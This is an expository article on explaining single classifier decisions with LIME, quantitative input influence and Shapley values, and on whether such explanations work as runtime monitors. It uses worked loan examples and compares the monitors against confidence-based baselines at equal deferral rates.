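# Explaining individual classifier decisions by input attribution, and using the explanations as runtime checks

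## What it means to explain one decision and to monitor a classifier at runtime

Input attribution explains a single decision of a machine-learning model by giving each input, such as an applicant's income or postcode, a number for how much it contributed to the result. People mostly use these numbers after a decision has been made, to inspect or contest it. Some researchers have also built attributions into running systems to warn that a decision may be wrong, that the incoming data have changed, or that someone has tampered with the input.

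An attribution can correctly describe what the model computed and still be useless as a warning, because a model can reach a wrong answer through its usual computation. Whether attributions are correct is therefore a separate question, with separate evidence, from whether alarms based on them predict failure better than signals that take less compute.

### Classifiers, scores and kinds of explanation

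A classifier is a learned function that assigns an input to one of several classes: an email to spam or not spam, a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Its features are its input variables, such as an income, a word or a pixel. Most classifiers compute a score for each class before they output a label. In a neural network the last step is usually the softmax function, which turns raw scores $z_k$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

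$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. For a yes-or-no decision, the operator can instead set a threshold and approve only when the score for "yes" exceeds, for example, 0.8. Attributions usually explain the score rather than the decision. The score changes gradually, and the decision changes only when the score crosses the threshold.

A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two can differ a good deal, because a feature that hardly matters on average may determine a particular decision.

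Methods also differ in the access they need. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and see outputs without seeing the model's weights or structure. Black-box methods feed the model perturbations, or changed copies of the input, and record how the output changes. LIME uses them to fit a simple model around one prediction, and quantitative input influence creates them by replacing inputs at random. Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. They compute how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly, and for a neural network, one backward pass computes all of these rates. Integrated gradients is a gradient method. SHAP, which also divides a prediction among its inputs, has both black-box and gradient versions.

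In a running system, perturbation methods may need hundreds of model runs for one explanation, while gradient methods cannot be used if the model is available only through a vendor's interface. The quality of the explanations may also differ. Schiller (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, compared the two families on a related task, attributing a model's uncertainty to its inputs. Gradient methods did better on consistency and on whether a deliberate increase in the model's uncertainty showed up in the attributions.

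### Dividing the credit for a loan

A lender's model might approve an application only if the applicant has both a stable job and a high income. If half of applicants meet each condition, independently of the other, the four combinations are equally common and the model approves one applicant in four.

If a classifier approves a loan only when the applicant has both a job and a sufficient income, removing either one turns an approval into a refusal. That is a reason to give each condition full credit for the approval, but the credits would then add up to twice the total available. An equal split seems natural because the rule treats the two conditions alike, but the amount to split depends on the applicant used for comparison. Compared with an applicant who has neither, the approval is a change from 0 to 1. Compared with the average applicant, whose chance of approval is one quarter, the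 change is only three quarters.

The model refuses an applicant who meets neither condition, and it still refuses if only the job or only the income changes. Testing one feature at a time therefore makes it seem that no feature mattered.

Anyone can read the rule in this example and check a proposed explanation against it. This is not possible for a network with millions of parameters, so it is hard to establish an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes. A faithful explanation also does not guarantee a good decision. If a clerk types an extra zero into the income field and the model approves the application, an attribution that gives income a large share of the credit is faithful even though the approval is a mistake.

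### Runtime verification, and why classifiers resist it

Runtime verification means checking a running system's behaviour against a stated specification. In its classical form it goes like this:

1. Engineers write a specification, often in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For the lender it might be: the system never pays out a loan before it has logged an approval.
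2. The running system produces a trace, the sequence of events so far.
3. A monitor, typically a small state machine that engineers derive from the specification, reads the trace one event at a time.
4. After each event the monitor outputs a verdict: true, false or inconclusive.

Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that the inconclusive verdict is needed because the monitor has only the beginning of an execution that may never end. For the lender's rule, the verdict stays inconclusive as long as every payment has an approval, since a violation could still come. It becomes false at the first payment without an approval and stays false. For a rule that something must eventually happen, the verdict is inconclusive until the event occurs, then stays true. For a few rules, such as "approvals recur forever", no finite trace can give a conclusive verdict.

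The monitor needs a rule whose terms it can check in the trace. This rule qualifies because each log entry either is a payment or is not. None of this requires knowledge of how the lender's software works.

Nobody has such a rule for "this image shows a pedestrian". Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the specification would be for a car's module that tells humans from other objects. Defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head doesn't solve the problem, because each of those is just as hard to define over pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes it as an open challenge. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*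 that a monitor also has no ground truth at runtime about whether an object is there, so it can detect perception errors only indirectly.

Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the whole system instead, with a rule that the car must keep a minimum distance from any object. Engineers can write that rule without mentioning the classifier. An example from Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, suggests a limit of this approach. An emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures distance but can't tell the two apart, and a car that stops for every object is hardly usable. The system's safety therefore still depends on the classifier.

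A monitor with a partial specification can work, but only for failures its rules cover. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor with written rules about detection confidence and consistency over time. For instance, a nearby pedestrian whom the system has been tracking should not disappear. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that the perception system itself gave no sign of. In the other two, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Although the pedestrian is in danger either way, the paper classes these misses as gaps in the specification rather than failures of the monitor.

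Most monitors for classifiers therefore check a substitute for correctness, such as the classifier's confidence, the familiarity of the input, or the plausibility of the explanation, meaning whether the attribution falls on features that ought to matter. An alarm is then evidence of a violation rather than proof, and its strength depends on how closely the substitute tracks actual errors. Checking plausibility assumes that wrong predictions come with odd-looking explanations. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, note that other researchers have challenged this assumption, having found that explanations often mislead and that small adversarial changes can distort them.

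### Where an explanation can enter a running system

A runtime monitor can use an attribution to check one decision before anyone acts on it. If the attribution looks wrong, the monitor blocks the action or defers, passing the case to a person or a safe fallback. The check has to be fast. For example, a car's camera system may run at ten frames a second, and the car keeps moving until the monitor raises an alarm.

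Tracking a stream of decisions is less time-sensitive. The monitor compares attributions over thousands of cases to detect distribution shift, a difference between the data in use and the training data. Operators use such indirect signs because true labels are often unavailable at runtime, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) observe in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies. Attributions can also show which features are causing a problem, which a rise in the model's uncertainty does not show by itself. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes training a second model to predict the first one's uncertainty, then attributing that prediction to the features.

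An attribution can also help a person review an alarm that another signal raised. In this role it has to direct the reviewer's attention well, which only a test with reviewers can establish, but it doesn't have to predict errors.

### Scoring a monitor

Testers score a monitor of single decisions by running it on cases whose correct answers they know. An alarm is true if the decision was wrong and false if the decision was correct. Recall is the share of wrong decisions that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that do. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends heavily on how rare errors are. If 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate raises 80 true alarms and 990 false ones, so its precision is about 0.07, or one true alarm in thirteen. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection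 and Attribution* (2026), monitors of AI agents had a precision between 0.06 and 0.25 at realistic failure rates, and the paper recommends using them to rank cases for human review.

Where an alarm leads to deferral, two other figures matter more. Most monitors compute a suspicion score $s(x)$ and accept the decision when it is at most a threshold $\tau$. For $N$ decisions, with $e_i = 1$ if decision $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise, Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, defines coverage $C$ and selective risk $R$ as

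$$C(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \le \tau\}}{N}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le \tau} e_i}{\#\{i : s_i \le \tau\}}$$

Coverage $C$ is the share of cases the system handles by itself, so the deferral rate is $1 - C$. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted cases. A lower threshold defers more cases and, if the score is informative, lowers the selective risk. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies this scheme to cervical screening, where the system keeps its most confident readings and defers the rest. The AUROC, a common summary that doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

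### The cheap rivals

The baselines for an explanation-based monitor are signals that take almost no computation. The simplest is the largest output probability $p_k$, and a monitor using it defers when the value is low. Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, uses all the probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable.

Both fail when the model is confidently wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to some digit for around 4,000 of them.

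Detectors of unfamiliar inputs address that weakness by comparing the network's internal values for a new input with those for the training data. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, which accounts for how the training values spread and vary together. These detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble a training class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors, since a classifier may label an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly.

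Despite its faults, the output probability has proved hard to beat at catching a classifier's errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested methods from several research fields on this task, under many kinds of distribution shift, and found the output probability the best overall. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still treats it as the standard, and reports that detectors built to flag unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse at predicting errors.

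### Comparing at the same deferral rate

Any monitor can reduce the errors that get through by deferring more cases, which makes careless comparisons easy to win. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and an explanation-based monitor competes with entropy:

| Monitor | Cases deferred | True alarms | False alarms | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-based | 300 | 70 | 230 | 30 of 700 (4.3%) |
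| Entropy, high threshold | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| Entropy, lower threshold | 300 | 80 | 220 | 20 of 700 (2.9%) |

On the first two rows the explanation-based monitor seems better, with more errors caught and a lower error rate among accepted cases. It also sends three times as many cases to human reviewers. Give entropy the same 300 deferrals and it wins on every count. (Deferring 300 cases at random would catch about 30 errors.)

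Gogulapati's measurements also show how comparing scores at different deferral rates can mislead. The classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. When each score defers 30% of the images, 157 errors remain with a simple feature-distance score and 43 with entropy. Yet the distance score looks better if its 30% deferral is compared with a 10% deferral by entropy, because the error rates among the remaining images are then 2.2% and 3.1%. These results come from one training run on one dataset, with a deliberately basic distance, so the size of the gap may differ in other systems.

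A score that does worse than a baseline on its own may still help when combined with other scores, but the combination needs testing too. When Gogulapati combined distance with output probability and entropy, the combination let through 171 errors at 20% deferral, compared with 98 for entropy alone. Shin and Kim instead used a distance designed to capture what the output probability misses, and their combined score matched or improved on the output probability in 382 of 385 test conditions, with the largest gains on natural shifts in the data. An attribution-based monitor should therefore be judged by how much it improves on the best low-compute signal at equal deferral, both alone and in combination. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* calls for a similar comparison for monitors of AI agents, where the low-compute signal is the length of the transcript.

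## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model to the classifier's scores on many perturbations of one input, and uses the model's coefficients as the attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs only black-box access to the classifier, so the same code can explain a random forest or a neural network. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that cite LIME and reviewed nearly fifty modified versions.

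### How LIME builds an explanation

A complicated model may behave almost linearly close to one input, much as a curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. LIME looks for that local straight line in six steps:

1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, for a photograph they are superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and for a table they are usually ranges, such as an income between 30,000 and 45,000. The original input becomes a row of ones, $x'$, with one entry per part. The classifier can go on using features that mean nothing to a person.
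2. Switch off random subsets of the parts. Each subset gives a row of ones and zeros, $z'$, which LIME turns back into a real input $z$, such as a text with words missing or a photograph with grey patches. The classifier then scores it, giving $f(z)$.
3. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original input: $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
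4. State what counts as a good explanation. LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ reproduces the classifier's scores near the input, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues made $\Omega$ infinite when $g$ used more than $K$ parts of the input. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 words out of 100, so LIME does not try every set. It chooses the parts with the Lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. LIME weakens this coefficient penalty until $K$ parts have entered the model. It then fits the linear model again by weighted least squares, using only those $K$ parts. A positive coefficient means that the part raised the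 score for the class, and a negative one means that it lowered it.

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two cases this method can't handle. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of patches can explain the decision. And if the model is far from linear even close to the input, a linear explanation may not be faithful. They suggested measuring how well $g$ fits the samples and showing the user the result with the explanation.

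### SP-LIME: which explanations to read

Reading thousands of explanations is impractical, so the same paper proposed a way to choose a few. SP-LIME ("submodular pick") starts from a table $W$ in which $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s coefficient in explanation $i$. It gives each feature an importance $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. It then looks for a set of at most $B$ explanations that maximizes the total importance of the features used in at least one of them.

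Suppose a lender can read only two of three explanations, and the importance scores are 3 for income, 2 for job, 1.5 for postcode and 1 for age. The first explanation uses income and job, the second income and postcode, and the third postcode and age. SP-LIME picks the first explanation, whose features have the highest total importance, 5. Income is now covered, so the second explanation would add only 1.5 for postcode. The third would add 2.5 for postcode and age, so SP-LIME picks it next.

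Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this greedy procedure always achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. SP-LIME is a tool for inspecting a model before deployment, and it does not assess new decisions.

### The loan example: the answer depends on the kernel

Take an applicant whom the lender's model approved for having both a stable job and a high income. Let LIME sample the four combinations equally often, and let each removed condition multiply a sample's weight by $q$, a number between 0 and 1:

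| Job | Income | Model's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 1 |
| kept | removed | 0 | $q$ |
| removed | kept | 0 | $q$ |
| removed | removed | 0 | $q^2$ |

In the weighted data the two conditions are independent, and each is present with probability $1/(1+q)$. When conditions are independent, a least-squares fit with an intercept gives each one a coefficient equal to the average score when it is present minus the average score when it is absent. Without the job, the score is always 0. With the job, the score is 1 if the income is also present and 0 otherwise, so it averages $1/(1+q)$. The job's coefficient is therefore $1/(1+q)$, and by symmetry so is the income's.

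As the kernel goes from very wide to very narrow, $q$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the coefficient rises from nearly 1/2 to nearly 1. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a formula for the standard software that gives the same result when each feature has two ranges. At the default width the paper reports, $q$ is about 0.7 and the coefficient about 0.6. However, the software normally cuts each feature into four ranges. If only the applicant's own range passes the test, the coefficient for a very wide kernel drops from nearly 1/2 to nearly 1/4.

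Both extremes make sense. The narrow kernel measures what happens if only this condition changes, and the wide kernel measures how much the condition matters when the other may be missing too. But a reader who sees "job: 0.6" cannot tell which mixture of the two it represents. The two coefficients add up to $2/(1+q)$, which ranges from 1 to 2. LIME therefore lacks completeness, the property that attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a reference output.

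For an applicant who meets neither condition, the same calculation gives each missing condition a coefficient of $-q/(1+q)$. This is close to −1/2 with a wide kernel, so the explanation shows both obstacles, but close to 0 with a narrow one, so it misses both, as testing one feature at a time does.

When a decision needs more than two things at once, the coefficients also depend on how LIME draws its samples. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) studies a detector that fires only if all the pixels of a shape are lit. If the shape stretches over $p$ patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 1/16 for five patches, even though the detector needs every one of them. The text version of LIME instead starts by picking how many words to delete, with every number equally likely. The formulas in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui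 and Garreau, 2020) imply that if a model needs five words at once, each word gets about 1/7 when the kernel is wide and the document long. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold for coefficients would have to allow for such differences.

### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose decisions they could trace to specific words. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words per decision. LIME then listed ten words for each decision, and on average these included more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. Another method, which removed one word at a time, did badly on the decision trees because removing a single word often left the output unchanged.

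This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features in a simple model. But recall only measures whether the right words are on the list, and the kernel width mainly affects the sizes of the coefficients. The experiment also used settings tuned by cross-validation and 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the current default for text.

In the next experiment, the researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user then decided which predictions to trust from the explanations alone. LIME had the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for all four kinds of classifier. The comparison was somewhat lopsided because the rule for distrusting a prediction depended on the explanation method. With LIME, the user distrusted a prediction if subtracting the marked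 features changed the linear model's answer. With the one-word-at-a-time method and with randomly chosen features, a single marked feature was enough. A random list of ten features contains at least one marked feature about 94% of the time, so those users distrusted nearly everything.

In this experiment, a prediction was "untrustworthy" if the model relied on the marked features to make it. Such a prediction could still be correct, so the result doesn't show that LIME can predict errors.

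In a third simulation, the researchers tested whether explanations help users choose between two models. They added ten features that were related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. Over 800 runs, simulated users who read LIME explanations picked the better forest more often than those who read the rival method's explanations. Using SP-LIME to select the examples helped most when users saw only a few.

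The experiments with people began with a similar problem in real data. A classifier had learned to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly from accidents of the collection. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand, and collected 819 new web pages on each subject to see how well the two would do elsewhere:

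| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test data | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing by test accuracy would select the wrong classifier. The researchers hired people online who knew a little about religion but were not machine-learning experts, and showed them six explanations from each classifier, with six words in each explanation. Each method of producing and choosing the explanations had 100 participants. Most participants picked the cleaned classifier under every method, and LIME combined with SP-LIME did best.

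Other participants tried to repair the original classifier by crossing out words that looked irrelevant. The classifiers did much better on the new web pages after three rounds, which took each line of participants under 11 minutes in total. With SP-LIME choosing the examples, participants removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the participants agreed on 174 of those words.

The best-known experiment is about huskies and wolves. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to answer "wolf" whenever it saw snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, ten of its predictions. Eight were correct. The errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's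 explanations for the same ten photographs, and answered again:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and so many students probably would not have settled on snow without the highlighted patches. But the study had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. It also had no good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations make people distrust good models as well. Anybody would recognise this flaw once it was pointed out, so whether explanations help with subtle flaws is a question for later studies with people.

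The husky classifier also shows why finding a flaw in a model is different from catching its errors. Suppose a monitor had raised an alarm whenever LIME highlighted snow. If half of the ten photographs showed wolves, then five animals stood in snow and the classifier was right about four of them, so the monitor would have raised one true alarm and four false ones. It might well have missed the error on the wolf without snow. None of the 2016 experiments measured whether LIME flags wrong decisions better than the classifier's own output probability.

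### Runs that disagree

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input fit the linear model to different data. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs on one photograph that highlight different regions. A monitor that uses such explanations to block decisions might block a decision on one run and allow the same decision on the next.

More samples reduce the problem. Garreau and his co-authors proved for tables, texts and images that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, but they can guarantee accurate coefficients only with an enormous number of samples. For images, the sample size they derive includes a factor of $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, while the software draws 1,000 samples. *GLIME* (2023) derives a sample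 size that grows exponentially with the number of features. Both sample sizes are sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough in practice. In Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, 1,000 samples gave coefficients close to the predicted ones, though the models were very simple.

The easiest repair is to fix the random seed, which makes every run give the same answer but doesn't make that answer more accurate. Better repairs change how LIME samples or fits. According to Knab and colleagues, S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs, BayLIME can add prior knowledge to the regression, and DLIME replaces random samples with neighbours from the training data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists DLIME as deterministic but warns that it may miss subtle patterns in the model. Gan and colleagues instead run the explainer many times on slightly noisy copies of the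 input and use a statistical test on the median to mark the regions that are reliably important. This multiplies the computation by the number of runs.

### The arbitrary kernel width

Even with unlimited samples, the coefficient in the loan example can lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1, depending on the width. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found a worse effect in *Explaining the Explainer*, where they applied a slightly simplified LIME to the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, which uses two of ten features with equal strength. At a width of 1, LIME gave these features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature vanished from the explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau found a review in which the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the width, and *Regional Explanations* (2026)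 still describes the choice as difficult, especially when there are many features.

Choosing the kernel width at which the linear model fits best can make the explanations less stable. In the loan example, the fit accounts for two thirds of the variation in the weighted scores under the widest kernel and nearly all of it under the narrowest, so this rule would always pick the narrowest. But few samples have any weight at that width, and the explanations vary more between runs. The variant OptiLIME chooses a width that balances fit and stability. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, solves almost the same regression with weights chosen to produce Shapley values, so it has no width to tune.

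Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, apart from sampling noise, standard LIME for tabular data gives a coefficient of zero to any feature that the model ignores. For a linear model, the coefficients are proportional to the model's own. Their analysis also implies that an applicant affects the samples and their weights only through the ranges into which the applicant's values fall. If the lender's income threshold lies in the middle of a range, an applicant just above it and one just below it get the same explanation, apart from noise, although the model approved one and refused the other. A monitor that compares attributions would miss this difference. Two applicants on either side of a range boundary can get quite different explanations for the same decision, and the monitor might raise an alarm.

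Some variants use a nonlinear model instead. A small decision tree can represent "job and income" exactly, which no linear model can, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses trainable trees. However, a tree doesn't provide one number per feature, which most attribution-based monitors take as input.

### Unrealistic inputs

LIME changes each feature independently of the others. In the lender's data, hardly anyone without a job has a high income, yet LIME samples that combination as often as any other. The training data may contain no such applicants, so the classifier's scores for them can be more or less arbitrary, but LIME still uses those scores to fit the linear model.

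For photographs, the samples are further from the original than "local" suggests. The image version paints over each patch with probability 1/2, so with 100 patches, nearly all samples lack between 40 and 60 of them. At the default width, these samples get weights between about 0.3 and 0.7. LIME therefore fits its simple model to the classifier's behavior on photographs with about half their patches painted over.

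The fill colour used to cover patches can make LIME's explanation misleading. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) discuss a photograph of a sticking plaster in which LIME failed to identify the plaster as the most important patch under all eight ways they tried of choosing the fill colour. If the fill resembles what it covers, or the outline of the patch gives the object away, covering the object hardly changes the score.

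Lindl and colleagues' variant, LILI, fills the gaps with a plausible background painted by a generative model. They measured realism as the distance between the altered images and real ones in a network's internal features, so lower is better. LILI scored 6.7 and ordinary LIME 30.5. An older variant that also used a generative model scored 56.5, so realistic filling depends on a good generator. But a good generator can also restore what LIME removed. It painted three rose hips back in from a few pixels left at the edge, so Lindl and colleagues widen each gap by a few pixels. LILI identified the plaster correctly, but it is slower than LIME and its explanations are less stable.

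It is hard to tell which of the many proposed fixes to LIME work best. Knab and colleagues found no available code for half of the variants they reviewed, and many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME.

### Can LIME run beside a live system?

In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one decision of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one decision of Inception, an image network, took about 10 minutes. Nearly all of this time is spent running the classifier on the samples, so LIME has become faster as hardware has improved. Lindl and colleagues ran it on a later version of Inception using an L40, a graphics processor for data centres. Each image took at most about 4.4 seconds, during which a car's camera running at ten frames a second would take up to about 44 frames.

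Smaller models are faster to explain. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 283 milliseconds per LIME explanation for a model that monitors temperature and power sensors in a data centre. The sensors send readings every ten seconds, so one processor could run LIME on about 35 such streams. LIME is too slow for some other systems. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025) describes a radio network that has 10 milliseconds for each decision, of which the model uses 5. SHAP with only 16 samples would add an estimated 15 milliseconds, and LIME by default draws 60 to 300 times as many samples.

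One way to save time is to use fewer samples. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that many of LIME's samples lie so far from the input that they get almost no weight, and it uses experimental design to choose more informative ones. Another way is to use a faster method where the model allows it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found LIME slower and less stable than SHAP, which has fast versions for some models, such as decision trees.

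Operators can also choose to explain only some decisions. Rajkumar and colleagues did this with a different, gradient-based explainer. Their controller computes a new explanation when the model's score departs from its recent average, when the inputs drift, or when the last explanation is too old. On a simulated 48-hour stream, it did so for about 8% of the temperature readings and 5% of the power readings. A similar controller would reduce LIME's average computing time per decision, though each new explanation would take as long as before. It would also run LIME mainly when the score or the inputs looked unusual, so a confident mistake on an ordinary-looking input could go unexplained.

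## Quantitative input influence: replacing inputs at random

Quantitative input influence (QII) measures how much a feature matters by replacing its value with one from a randomly chosen member of the population and seeing how the model's decisions change. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) proposed it in the same year that LIME appeared. Both methods need only black-box access to the model, but QII also needs a dataset of the people the model classifies, which supplies the replacement values. Unlike LIME, it therefore has no kernel width to choose, though its results depend on who is in the dataset.

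### Choosing what to explain

An analyst first picks a quantity of interest $Q$, which can be any number that describes the model's behaviour, such as the share of women it would hire. The influence of feature $i$ is then

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

Here $X$ is a person from the population, and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same person with feature $i$ replaced by that of a second, independently chosen person.

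To explain one decision, the analyst sets $Q$ to the probability that the model approves that person. Suppose the person is an approved applicant in the loan example, where half of all applicants have a stable job and, independently, half have a high income. With the applicant's real data, the probability of approval is 1. Replacing the applicant's job status with a random draw gives a stable job half the time, so the probability falls to 1/2. The influence of job status is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and income has the same influence.

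Datta and colleagues measure a feature's overall importance by counting how often replacing its value at random would change the classifier's decision about a person, in either direction, and averaging this over the population.

$Q$ can also describe a group. The paper's example is a moving company whose classifier receives each applicant's gender and weight-lifting ability, among other inputs. The classifier approves 20% of women. When an analyst randomly replaces the women's gender, that share stays the same, but when the analyst replaces their lifting ability, it rises. To see why, suppose the classifier looks only at lifting ability, 20% of women and 60% of men can lift enough, and half of the applicants are women. A randomly drawn lifting ability is then good enough 40% of the time:

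| Input replaced at random | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Gender | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Lifting ability | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The columns always group applicants by their real gender. Lifting ability has an influence of −20 points on the women's approval rate and 40 points on the gap, and gender has no influence on either. The correlation between gender and hiring could not reveal this, because it would be the same if the company ignored lifting ability and approved 20% of women and 60% of men. This difference matters legally because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

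Datta and colleagues measure group disparity as the difference between groups. US employment practice often uses a ratio instead, under the "80% rule" that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for others. Datta and colleagues chose the difference because the ratio is unstable when a model approves few people.

### Inputs that matter only together

For the loan applicant with neither a job nor a high income, each input has an influence of 0 when tested alone. Datta and colleagues found the same thing in a classifier they trained on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence.

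The paper therefore defines the influence of a set of features $S$. The analyst replaces all the features in $S$ at once with values from one randomly chosen person, so that the new values are consistent with each other. For the approved loan applicant, replacing both features lowers the chance of approval from 1 to 1/4, so the joint influence is 3/4. For the applicant with neither, the chance rises from 0 to 1/4, so the joint influence is −1/4. The minus sign means that the applicant's real values count against approval.

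A feature's marginal influence is how much replacing it adds to the influence of the features already replaced. For the approved applicant, the job's marginal influence depends on the order of replacement. It is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 if the analyst replaces the income first, and 1/2 if the analyst replaces the job first.

The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, where the problem is how to divide what a group earns among its members. In QII the features take the place of the players, and the joint influence $v(S)$ takes the place of the earnings. With $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

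$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Bigl[v\bigl(P_i(\sigma)\cup\{i\}\bigr) - v\bigl(P_i(\sigma)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\sigma$, and $P_i(\sigma)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order. The approved applicant's job gets 1/2 when it comes first and 1/4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3/8. The same calculation works for every kind of applicant:

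| Applicant has | Job alone replaced | Income alone replaced | Both replaced | Shapley value of job | Shapley value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Job only | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

For the applicant with neither condition, the Shapley values show both obstacles, but the single influences don't show either. The Shapley values don't show that removing only one obstacle wouldn't help. The applicant with only a job gets a small positive value for it, because having a job would help if the income were different.

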